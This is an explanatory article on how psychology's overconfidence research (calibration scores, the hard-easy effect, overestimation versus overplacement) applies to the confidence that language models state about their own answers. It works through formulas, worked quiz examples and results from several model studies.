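# What human overconfidence research says about how language models judge themselves

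## How confidence is measured in people and in language models

Overconfidence research is the branch of psychology that compares how sure people are with how often they are right. In a typical experiment, participants answer a long list of questions and, after each answer, give the probability that it is correct. Researchers then count how many answers were correct. Over about fifty years, these experiments have revealed consistent errors, and psychologists have tried to train people out of them. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same questions and attach a probability to each answer, so researchers have begun to run the human experiments on them. The results matter in practice because a system that works on someone's behalf has to act on some of its answers and hold back on others, often with only its own confidence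 as a guide.

### Scoring confidence against the truth

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often she is right. Of the answers a calibrated person gives at 80 percent, 80 percent are correct. If only 70 percent are correct, she is overconfident, and if 95 percent are, she is underconfident. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) introduces the idea by contrasting one claim with many. If someone puts 70 percent on a single claim and it is false, the figure may still have been sensible. If she puts 70 percent on 10,000 independent claims and only 25 are true, something is wrong with her numbers. Researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence and plot the share correct in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated person's points fall on the diagonal.

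The simplest summary number is the overconfidence score:

overconfidence score = mean confidence − proportion correct

A negative value means underconfidence. Because the score is an average, errors in opposite directions cancel. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by taking the size of the gap in each bin before averaging, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |proportion correct in bin − mean confidence in bin|

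Suppose a quiz taker gives 100 answers. She puts 95 percent confidence on 40 of them and gets 34 right, which is 85 percent. She puts 70 percent on the other 60 and gets 45 right, which is 75 percent. She is ten points overconfident in the upper bin and five points underconfident in the lower one. These errors nearly cancel in her overconfidence score, which is her mean confidence of 0.80 minus her accuracy of 0.79, or 0.01. Her ECE counts both errors and comes to 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07.

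A third measure, the Brier score, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and lower is better. For the same quiz taker:

Brier score = (34 × 0.05² + 6 × 0.95² + 45 × 0.30² + 15 × 0.70²) ÷ 100 = 0.169

Her six errors at 95 percent confidence account for almost a third of the total, while her 34 successes at that level add almost nothing.

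The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when one reports one's true probability. The proof is short. Let p be the true probability of being right and r the reported one. The expected score is then

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
= r² − 2pr + p
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when r equals p, so an honest report gives the lowest expected penalty. Squaring matters because, under a penalty equal to the plain distance between report and outcome, someone who is 70 percent sure would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70 percent and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

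None of this yet covers discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure has an unwieldy name, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting. Calibration and discrimination can come apart completely. As Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, point out, a system that guesses at random on two-option questions and always reports 50 percent has a perfect ECE. The quiz taker's 100 answers show the same thing if she leaves the answers alone and changes only the reports:

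| Reports on the same 100 answers | Overconfidence score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent on 40, 70 percent on 60 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.169 | 0.57 |
| 85 percent on 40, 75 percent on 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.164 | 0.57 |
| 79 percent on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.166 | 0.50 |

The flat report of 79 percent scores better than her original on ECE and even on the Brier score, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The Brier score combines calibration and sorting power, and a formula by the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates them. The score equals the inherent uncertainty of the questions, plus calibration error, minus resolution, which measures sorting power. For the first row, that is 0.1659 + 0.0055 − 0.0024 = 0.1690.

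### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for different errors that can occur separately. Moore and Healy (2008) distinguished them in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, using quizzes as examples. A student who thinks he got five of ten questions right when he got three shows overestimation, which means believing he did better than he did. A student who guesses that her score is the best in the class when half the class beat her shows overplacement, which means overrating herself relative to others.

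Overprecision is being too certain of a belief, so that the stated range or probability distribution is too narrow. Suppose 100 students are each at least 90 percent sure that they scored below five, but 20 of them scored above five. They are overprecise without being boastful, since they are too sure that they did badly.

By Moore and Healy's count, about 64 percent of empirical studies on overconfidence dealt with overestimation, 31 percent with overprecision and 5 percent with overplacement. Roughly three quarters of the work on overestimation relied on item confidence, the probability a participant gives that one particular answer is correct. That method can't separate overestimation from overprecision. In one question from the early experiments, participants chose whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. A participant who picks "liqueur" and is too sure of it has overestimated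 her chance of earning the point and has also put too much certainty in a belief about absinthe, and the same number measures both errors. Separating them requires a case where someone is too sure she did badly. That can't happen on a single two-option item, because anyone convinced that "precious stone" was wrong would have chosen "liqueur".

Researchers can separate overestimating a score from being too certain of the estimate by asking people how many questions they got right on a whole test and how likely each possible score is. A student may, for example, underestimate her total but be far too certain of that low figure. Most tests on language models still use item confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, including Moore, measured eleven models this way in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) and acknowledge that their results cannot separate the two errors.

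### Getting a confidence figure out of a model

With a model there are four common ways to obtain the number, and they can give very different values for the same answer.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Token probability is the probability the model gives to the text of an answer. On a multiple-choice question, this might be the probability of the letter "B". For a longer answer, researchers often take the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities so that length doesn't count against it. Token probability measures how expected the wording is at that point in the text, which is related to whether the answer is true but not the same. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where every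 word follows naturally from the last but the claim is false.

The token score also depends heavily on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question sets, holding each answer fixed and changing only the preceding text. The mean token score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 inside the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ordering of the answers also changed, with AUROC rising from 0.57 to 0.76. When a model writes out its working first and ends by naming option C, the letter C is almost bound to follow. Michael and colleagues note that its probability is then a biased guide to how sure the model was.

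Stated confidence is a probability that a model writes out when asked how sure it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), for example, shows the model a question with a proposed answer and asks for a number from 0, "completely unsure", to 100, "absolutely certain". This method works on any chatbot, even if its maker does not release token probabilities, and it is the closest match to what psychologists ask people. But the number is itself generated text and follows patterns found in other text. Xiong and colleagues found that models mostly gave figures between 80 and 100 percent, typically in multiples of five, much as people do when they talk about confidence.

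A model's stated confidence also depends on the form of the question. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small models for their confidence in three formats: a number, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with points lost for errors. The three should agree closely if they reflect one underlying state. However, the rank correlation between the number and the label was only 0.13, and the correlation between the number and the choice to answer was slightly negative. Nearly nine in ten of the numerical replies were 90 or higher, yet in 27 percent of those cases the same model passed on the question when it could lose points. The largest model tested had seven billion parameters, so these inconsistencies may well be milder in the big commercial systems.

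Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and then choose whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while token probability predicted the two about equally well. A model that simply withholds whatever it has rated low could produce the same result for stated confidence, even if its ratings were honest. To test for this, Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything it shared with token probability. The remainder still predicted the decision to commit, but its link to correctness fell to near chance. On this evidence, stated confidence is partly a readiness to commit to an answer, which is related to the chance of being right but is not a clean estimate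 of it.

The third method ignores what the model writes about itself and looks at agreement among repeated samples. Put the same question to the model ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and take the share of runs that give the same answer:

agreement = runs giving the chosen answer ÷ all runs

If seven of a model's ten answers to a question match, its confidence score is 0.7. The score measures how stable the answer is, so a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 1.0. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) compare this measure to psychologist Asher Koriat's theory that people feel sure to the extent that the candidate answers they think of agree.

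In the small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, agreement sorted answers better than stated confidence did. On 842 questions it had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032), although its ECE was about twice as bad. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) found that in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, agreement generally did worse than stated confidence, even with eight samples. Averaging the two did best. In mathematics, combining both measures over two samples gave an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.71 for a single stated figure.

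Finally, researchers can show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and read the probability of the token for "true". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced this measure in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* and named it P(True). Because the model makes a yes-or-no choice, the probability no longer splits between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". P(True) reflects the model's judgment of a finished answer, while token probability reflects how likely the model is to write that answer. P(True) tended to be near 50 percent and was poorly calibrated with no examples in the prompt, but became reasonably well calibrated with twenty.

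No single method is always the best calibrated. Tian and colleagues reported that stated confidence was better calibrated than the model's own probabilities in several 2023 chatbots, often halving the ECE. But they estimated those probabilities from ten samples per question, so they were comparing stated confidence with agreement among samples. Kim and Kang found that changing only the text before the answer changed whether stated confidence or token probability was better calibrated in 8 of 20 settings. A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how its confidence was measured.

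### Why a human result might hold for a model, and why it might not

Language models learn from human writing, in which people often sound sure. The round numbers models give when stating their confidence look like imitation of that writing, and models could have learned to be overconfident the same way.

A second reason applies to any judge, with or without a mind. Suppose a judge will get 90 percent right on one test and 50 percent on another, but has only a rough sense of which is which. Her sensible estimates will be closer together than her true scores, perhaps 80 and 60 percent. She will then be underconfident on the easy test and overconfident on the hard one, even if she isn't vain. Moore and Healy base their account of human errors on this kind of imperfect self-knowledge. A language model with noisy information about itself should show some of the same patterns.

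Other explanations of the human findings require something a model lacks. Some psychologists hold that people overrate themselves because thinking well of themselves is pleasant, and a model has no self-esteem to protect. But if a model shows the same pattern as people, noise is not the only possible explanation. The model may have copied the phrasing of people who did have self-esteem to protect. Companies also train models on human ratings, and if the raters like an assured tone, training will favour one.

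During training, a base model, one trained only to predict text, is scored on every token with a proper scoring rule, which gives it practice in assigning probabilities that no person has had. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow instructions and please users. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found that the instruction-tuned model's token probabilities were worse calibrated in every pair. Whether a model is calibrated like a person can therefore depend on whether one tests its base or instruction-tuned version.

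"One's own answer" also means something different for a person than for a model. A person who rates her answer can remember hesitating over it. A model usually has only the text and, as Kadavath and colleagues remark, no explicit way to distinguish its own words from someone else's.

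## Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff drew attention to this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, in 1977. Their participants answered two-choice general-knowledge questions and gave a probability between 50 and 100 percent that each answer was right. According to *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000), these participants were overconfident on question sets where they got fewer than about 75 percent right, and underconfident where they got more. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) puts that threshold nearer 80 percent.

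The 1976 review by Lichtenstein and colleagues appears to describe the same experiments. In one of the hardest, participants studied stock-market charts and predicted whether each stock would be higher or lower three weeks later. They got 47 percent right, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Across 16 experiments, mean confidence followed difficulty, with a correlation of 0.91, but it ranged only from 65 to 86 percent, while accuracy ranged from 43 to 92 percent.

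That is enough to produce the effect. Take a judge whose confidence moves half as much as her accuracy, around a midpoint of 75 percent:

confidence = 75 + 0.5 × (accuracy − 75)

| Accuracy on the test | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 65 | +10 |
| 65 | 70 | +5 |
| 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 85 | 80 | −5 |
| 95 | 85 | −10 |

Across the five tests, her average overconfidence is zero. If confidence changes by b points for each one-point rise in accuracy, the overconfidence score changes by b − 1 points, which here is −0.5. Adding ten points to all her confidence figures doesn't change that slope, but it moves the point where her confidence equals her accuracy from 75 to 95 percent. So a judge's confidence can respond too little to difficulty, and it can separately be too high on average.

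In their 1980 study, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff directly measured how much confidence changes with difficulty. They used 500 questions such as which of two cities has more people, and set the difficulty in advance from the ratio between the two numbers. Las Vegas against Miami, for example, is harder than a village against a capital. Participants got 81 percent of the easy half right and 58 percent of the hard half. The confidence of twelve untrained people changed only 0.37 times as much as their accuracy. For eight people who had worked on confidence research and knew about the effect, the figure was 0.60. These experts had also overcorrected for overconfidence and were underconfident by seven points on average. As a result, their crossing point, where confidence equals accuracy, was about 58 percent, compared with 78 percent for the untrained group, so it is not always near 75 percent.

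### Bias or artefact

Some psychologists took the effect as evidence about how people think. One proposal was that people search their memory mainly for reasons that support the answer they have chosen. This might explain overconfidence on hard tests, but Juslin and colleagues question whether it can explain underconfidence on tests where people get more than 75 percent right, since people would then have to search mainly for reasons against their answer. They argue that three features of the measurement can create the effect without any such bias.

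One explanation is that the confidence scale has limits. With two options, confidence runs from 50 to 100 percent. If people get half the questions right, their mean confidence can't be lower than their accuracy, so any error has to be overconfidence. If they get everything right, any error has to be underconfidence. Small slips in reporting confidence are therefore enough to produce overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, because someone who is guessing can only slip upwards and someone who is privately certain can only slip downwards. Juslin and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.02 for these slips, or a typical slip of about 14 points, from almost 40,000 responses collected in their own laboratory. In their model, slips of this size would by themselves produce six points of overconfidence on a test with 50 percent correct and six points of underconfidence on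 a test with 100 percent correct.

They call another problem linear dependency. A hard-easy graph plots confidence minus accuracy against accuracy, so accuracy appears on both axes. Any luck in the accuracy figure pushes a point to the right and down, or to the left and up. Their illustration has a judge whose true accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.75 on every test:

| | True accuracy | Mean confidence | Observed accuracy | Observed overconfidence |
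|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky test | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Unlucky test | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | +0.05 |

The tests are equally hard and the judge is perfectly calibrated, yet the graph has a slope of −1 and crosses zero at exactly 75 percent. Luck of this size is common, since a test of 50 questions with a true accuracy of 0.75 has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 50), or about six points. The early experimenters had partly guarded against this by choosing hard and easy questions from one group's results and giving them as separate tests to new groups of 48 and 45 people. They found essentially the same curves.

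The remaining problem is regression. In Moore and Healy's account, any judge with only a rough sense of how hard a test is makes estimates that are pulled towards the middle. Unlike the other two problems, this is a stable fact about the judge and would show up again on fresh questions. Juslin and colleagues accept that regression is a more genuine effect, but they doubt that it shows a bias in thinking.

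To see how much of the effect remained after these objections, they reviewed studies with two-choice general-knowledge questions, covering 130 independent groups of participants. For 95 groups someone had selected the questions, and for the other 35 the researchers had drawn them at random from a defined set, such as all the countries in the world. Mean confidence was 73 percent in both cases, but accuracy was 64 percent on the selected questions and 72 percent on the random ones, so overconfidence was nine points on the former and one point on the latter. They attribute the difference to quiz writers' preference for surprising facts, for which a sensible rule of thumb gives the wrong answer. Difficulty doesn't explain the whole difference, because when they matched selected and random sets at 65 percent correct, overconfidence was still ten points in the selected sets and five in the random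 ones.

The random sets still showed a hard-easy effect, with a slope of −0.53. Juslin and colleagues had the raw data for 17 samples from their own laboratory, so they could try to correct the effect in those. Correcting for the ends of the scale alone changed the slope from −0.63 to −0.41. Removing linear dependency alone, by measuring difficulty on one half of each sample and overconfidence on the other, changed it to −0.42. With both corrections, the slope was −0.20 and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

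Their conclusion that the effect nearly disappears seems too strong. The 95 percent confidence interval around −0.20 runs from −0.47 to +0.07, so the data also fit a judge whose confidence moves only about half as much as her accuracy. The authors warn that errors may build up when one correction is applied on top of another. The psychologist Edgar Merkle also notes that the estimate of random slips probably includes some systematic bias, in which case the correction would remove part of the effect it was meant to isolate.

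Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (2009), took the argument further with a short proof. Let d be the share correct on a test and f the mean confidence. A hard-easy effect means that, across tests, d has a negative covariance with f − d:

cov(d, f − d)
= cov(d, f) − var(d)
= sd(d) × [corr(d, f) × sd(f) − sd(d)]

The sign depends on the term in brackets. A correlation can't exceed 1, so that term is negative whenever confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. A student who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes, answering at random, has a correlation of zero and will show the effect. A judge whose probabilities are all exactly right will also show it, because luck in her answers makes her accuracy vary more than her confidence. Merkle concludes that we can't tell from the presence of the effect how good a judge is or how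 she arrives at her confidence.

The proof concerns only the sign of the slope, so its size can still be informative. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge takes tests of 50 questions, with her probabilities spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent and a mean confidence that varies from test to test with a standard deviation of ten points. Luck adds a variance of about 0.0033 to her accuracy, on top of a real variance of 0.01, which makes her slope about −0.25. With 5,000 questions per test, it would be almost zero. A judge who is insensitive to difficulty would keep a negative slope however long the tests were. An experiment with no luck in its accuracy figures could therefore distinguish the two judges, and researchers have now built one for language models.

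### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues registered their plans in advance and tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI, three Claude models, two Gemini models, two DeepSeek models and two sizes of Llama 3.1. For multiple-choice questions, the model reasoned briefly, chose an answer and gave a probability for every option. Overall, the study reports mean confidence of 88 percent and accuracy of 79 percent. Averaging its results for the eleven models on each question set gives the following picture:

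| Question set | Task | Questions | Mean confidence | Mean accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 995 | 91 | 96 | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 173 | 82 | 94 | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92 | 82 | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test | 86 | 84 | 59 | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer, true or false | 1,790 | 69 | 52 | +17 |
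| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 751 | 61 | 53 | +7 |

Weighting these rows by the number of questions gives overall figures of about 81 and 72 percent. Both are lower than the published figures, but the gap is still nine points.

The first four rows show the human pattern, with underconfidence on the two easiest sets and the most overconfidence on the hardest. The last two rows don't belong in that ranking. In HaluEval, the researchers supplied the answers and made about half of them false, so the 52 percent describes those answers, not the models' performance. In LifeEval, even the best possible guesses would score only 57 percent on average.

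The average for the logic puzzles hides two very different groups. Four models got at least 95 percent right. The other seven got between 29 and 45 percent right, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 26 to 55 points. GPT-4o was 86 percent confident and got 36 percent right, while o3 was 82 percent confident and got 97 percent right. Since the questions were identical, their content can't explain why one model was overconfident and the other underconfident. What differed was how hard the puzzles were for the model answering them. (The set is small because the researchers kept only questions on which every model gave a usable reply, 86 out of 230, and these may not be typical.)

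This pattern makes calibration harder to track over time, because a fixed test gets easier as models improve. Overconfidence on the test can shrink, or turn into underconfidence, even if a model's confidence gets no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

The results on the trivia questions are harder to explain as an artefact. Juslin and colleagues proposed that overconfidence on tests where people score above 75 percent would be clear evidence of a bias, since all the problems they describe push towards underconfidence there. In their review, they found no significant case of this with randomly drawn questions. Ten of the eleven models scored above 75 percent on BoolQ, and nine of those ten were overconfident, by 8 to 15 points. BoolQ may contain some misleading questions or wrong answer keys, which would lower accuracy but not confidence. Even so, a weak response to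 difficulty would not be enough to produce this result, and the models' confidence was also too high in general.

### Guessing an age at death

Logic puzzles differ from science questions in much more than difficulty, so comparing question sets leaves doubt about whether difficulty explains the results. Michael and colleagues wrote LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and asks the model to guess the age of death. The model then states how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For example, if the model guesses that an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die at 78, and the margin is 5 years, it has to say how likely he is to die between 73 and 83.

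Nobody has to wait for this man to die, because the US Social Security Administration publishes life tables with the chance of dying at each age. For a guess g and a margin r, the true probability is

P = sum over ages i from g − r to g + r of S(i) × q(i)

where S(i) is the chance that someone of that sex survives from the stated age to age i, and q(i) is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The highest probability that any guess could achieve is the question's ceiling, and difficulty is one minus the ceiling. It is easy to come within 20 years for a man who is already 80, and hard to come within one year for a newborn.

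With a margin of one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2 percent and the true probability was 9.6 percent. With a margin of 20 years, mean confidence was 80.5 percent and the true probability was 92.0 percent. Confidence rose by 46 points, a little over half the 82-point rise in the true probability. A one-year margin covers only three ages, so to be 34 percent sure, a model would have to give each age a chance of more than 11 percent on average.

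These accuracy figures come from a formula, so chance doesn't affect them and linear dependency isn't a problem. A perfect judge would have a slope of zero on LifeEval. The other two problems remain. Confidence can't go below 0 or above 100 percent, so errors will tend to be upward near 10 percent and downward near 90 percent. This effect is probably small. If the models' reports had as much random error as those of the people Juslin and colleagues studied, with a standard deviation of 14 points, a true 9.6 percent would produce an average report of about 12 percent, and a true 92 percent would produce about 90.

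That leaves regression, in the sense that the models' confidence follows the true probability only loosely. In ordinary quizzes this is understandable, since a judge often can't tell a hard question from an easy one. On LifeEval a judge can tell, because each question states the margin, and a one-year margin is obviously harder to hit than a twenty-year one. A judge who knew little about mortality might misjudge the size of the difference, but it is difficult to see why she would nearly ignore it, as some of the models did.

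To compare models, the researchers regressed each one's overconfidence on difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means that overconfidence doesn't change with difficulty, and a coefficient of 1 means that confidence hardly responds to difficulty. The average was 0.168 for the five models marketed by their makers as reasoning models and 0.732 for the six chat models. Because most models' guesses scored close to the ceiling, these averages mean roughly that confidence moved 0.83 and 0.27 times as much as the true probability. For untrained people in 1980, it moved 0.37 times as much, although they answered a different kind of question on a scale that started at 50 percent. Claude Haiku 3 had the highest coefficient, 0.996, with a mean confidence of 80 percent against a true probability of 53 percent. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest, 0.053.

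The correlation between stated confidence and true probability was also far higher for the reasoning models (0.94) than for the chat models (0.48). The reasoning models' figures were less coarse, with multiples of five in 61 percent of cases, compared with 91 percent for the chat models.

One reason for caution about this contrast is that some models could recall the life tables. The researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, check all the written reasoning for actual life-table values. It found strong evidence of them in 71 percent of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in half of those from o3, and in none from GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3. A model that recalls the table can calculate the probability without estimating its own uncertainty. When the researchers kept only answers with no sign of the tables, the averages barely moved, to 0.197 and 0.728. But this left only 35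 to 45 answers for each of the three reasoning models that had used the tables most, and o3's coefficient rose from 0.189 to 0.412. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that rarely used the tables, provides better evidence. Its coefficient was 0.177 on 692 answers with no sign of the tables, compared with 0.598 on 706 such answers for GPT-4o.

The other reason is that the labels may not describe how the models worked. Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as a chat model in the study, but it solved 97 percent of the logic puzzles and had a LifeEval coefficient of 0.192, much like the reasoning models. Without it, the chat average would be 0.84. The two Claude Sonnet models count as reasoning models but solved fewer than half of the puzzles. The contrast between the groups is large, but showing that longer reasoning causes it would require varying the length of reasoning within a single model. All eleven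 models date from 2025 or earlier, so showing whether the chat group's insensitivity persists would require testing newer ones.

### People and models on the same questions

Unlike Michael and colleagues, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested people as well as models, giving both the same questions in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. They automatically generated yes-or-no questions by using logical rules to combine facts from Wikidata, a public database, so that the questions and their answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Five models answered 10,000 of these questions. For the comparison with people, the researchers checked 2,000 questions by hand for ambiguity and gave ten to each person they recruited online. The main analysis included 545 of these participants, who could win a bonus under a rule that made reporting their confidence honestly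 the best strategy.

The table below shows the results on the shared questions. Its last two columns describe the straight line the researchers fitted to accuracy at each level of stated confidence.

| | Correct (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) | Predicted correct when 100% sure (%) | Points of accuracy lost per point of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66 | 70 | 4 | 81 | 0.52 |
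| o1 | 81 | 96 | 15 | 92 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 94 | 26 | 84 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 85 | 24 | 84 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62 | 95 | 33 | 64 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 95 | 60 | 42 | 1.49 |

The models overestimated their accuracy by 15 to 60 points, while people overestimated theirs by four. (The range of 20 to 60 points in the paper's summary is for the full set of 10,000 questions.) The clearest comparison is between GPT-4o and the human participants, who were right about equally often, although GPT-4o was 24 points more confident. GPT-3.5 was right less than half the time but was 95 percent confident.

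When people were completely sure, they were wrong about a fifth of the time, much like GPT-4o, but the two differed at lower confidence. According to the fitted lines, people who were 90 percent sure were right 76 percent of the time, so their overconfidence fell from 19 points to 14. At 50 percent, they were slightly underconfident, getting 54 percent right. At 90 percent confidence, GPT-4o was right only about 58 percent of the time, so its overconfidence doubled from 16 points to about 32. Overconfidence also rose, though less sharply, for o1, Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5, but not for Llama 3.2.

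Sun and colleagues interpret this as a stark case of the Dunning-Kruger effect. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning proposed that people who lack a skill also lack the ability to notice that they lack it, so the weakest performers overrate themselves the most. Critics replied that regression to the mean predicts much the same pattern, since people who score at the bottom can hardly rate themselves any lower. Sun and colleagues apply the idea within a single model. A person asked about a Roman emperor may realise that she knows little Roman history, but a model, they argue, cannot tell that Roman figures are missing from its training data, so it becomes less aware of its limits on topics where it is less certain. On this reading, a steeper line means a stronger effect.

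The regression account fits the human line well. If people report their confidence honestly but with some noise, some of those who say 100 percent will have overshot, and some of those who say 50 percent will have undershot. This flattens the line to a slope below 1, with overconfidence at the top and underconfidence at the bottom. Noise alone can't produce a slope of 2.65. That requires stated confidence to stay within a narrow range, so that a small drop in confidence accompanies a large drop in accuracy. The models' confidence did stay within a narrow range. GPT-4o's had a standard deviation of under 6 points, compared with 20 for people, whose most common answer was 50 percent.

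A model that keeps its confidence scores within too narrow a range shows the same insensitivity to difficulty that produces the hard-easy effect. It can do this even if it has some sense of what it doesn't know, and several of the study's results suggest that these models do. The researchers also asked each model how sure it was of its facts and how sure it was of its reasoning. When they multiplied the two ratings to get a confidence score for the full set of questions, GPT-4o's slope fell from 2.57 to 1.54 and o1's from 2.77 to 1.64. The multiplication changed only the spread of the scores, not the answers or whatever the models knew about their limits.

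The slope would also give the most accurate models, o1 and GPT-4o, the worst Dunning-Kruger effect, which is the reverse of what Kruger and Dunning proposed. Llama 3.2's slope was close to the human one, even though its confidence explained only 0.3 percent of the variation in whether its answers were right, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4o and 5 percent for people. By this measure, GPT-4o's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as people's did, though the human figure is probably too low because it pools hundreds of people who use the confidence scale differently.

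Comparing models comes closer to the original idea. GPT-3.5 was the least accurate and most overconfident, and o1 was the most accurate and least overconfident. But four of the five models had a mean confidence of 94 to 96 percent regardless of their accuracy. As Merkle's proof implies, if every model is equally confident, the least accurate one is automatically the most overconfident. The figures would look the same if each model had learned to write "95 percent" by default.

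Regression makes a judge too sure on some questions and not sure enough on others, so it can't explain why the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of 26 points on questions where people with the same accuracy were off by four. A habit of sounding sure, whether from human text or from later training, would explain the gap, but these data can't show where the habit came from. On the fitted line for the shared questions, GPT-4o was right about half the time when it stated 87 percent confidence, which on a yes-or-no question is no better than guessing.

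## Estimating one's own score on a ten-question quiz

Most of these results come from item confidence, which can't separate overestimation from overprecision. To separate the two, Moore and Healy had 82 students each take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics, such as geography and music. Each student used 11 sliders, one for each score from 0 to 10, to divide 100 percent of probability among the scores. The mean of that distribution is her estimate of her score, and its width shows how certain she is.

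Each student made five of these estimates per round. Before seeing the quiz, she predicted her own score and the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. She estimated both again after answering. Then she marked her own quiz and estimated the other person's score once more. She learned both scores at the end of the round.

The quiz itself paid up to $25, depending on how the student ranked against others. Each estimate paid up to $2 more, by this rule:

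payment in dollars = 1 + 2 × (probability given to the actual score) − (sum of the squares of all 11 probabilities)

A student who was certain and right earned $2, one who was certain and wrong earned nothing, and one who gave every score the same probability earned $1.09. The payment was $2 minus a Brier score summed over the 11 possible scores, so students did best by reporting their probabilities honestly.

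### Opposite errors on easy and hard quizzes

Moore and Healy measured overplacement with a correction for real differences in performance, so that a student who thinks she is better and is better gets a score of zero:

overplacement = (own estimated score − other's estimated score) − (own actual score − other's actual score)

The table gives the averages for estimates made just after the quiz. The last column can be calculated from the others if the earlier participants scored the same on average as the students judging them.

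| Quizzes | Actual score | Estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement | Implied estimate of the other's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 | 8.16 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 | 5.89 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 | 2.86 |

On the hard quizzes, students got less than one question right on average, thought they had got one and a half, and thought other people had got nearly three. They overestimated their own scores but still believed they had done worse than others. On the easy quizzes, they underestimated their own scores and believed they had done better than others. Across the 18 quizzes, overestimation (of one's own score) and overplacement (of oneself relative to others) had a correlation of −0.64.

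General vanity is a poor explanation for this, because before the quizzes students expected an average score of 5.36 both for themselves and for the other person.

The reversal also explains why earlier findings seemed to contradict each other. Studies that found overestimation had mostly used hard trivia questions, while the best-known findings of overplacement came from tasks most people find easy, such as driving. People rate themselves below average at hard tasks such as juggling and riding a unicycle. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, students gave themselves a 6 percent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon.

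### Why the errors reverse

Moore and Healy's theory assumes only that people have imperfect information about how they did and worse information about how others did.

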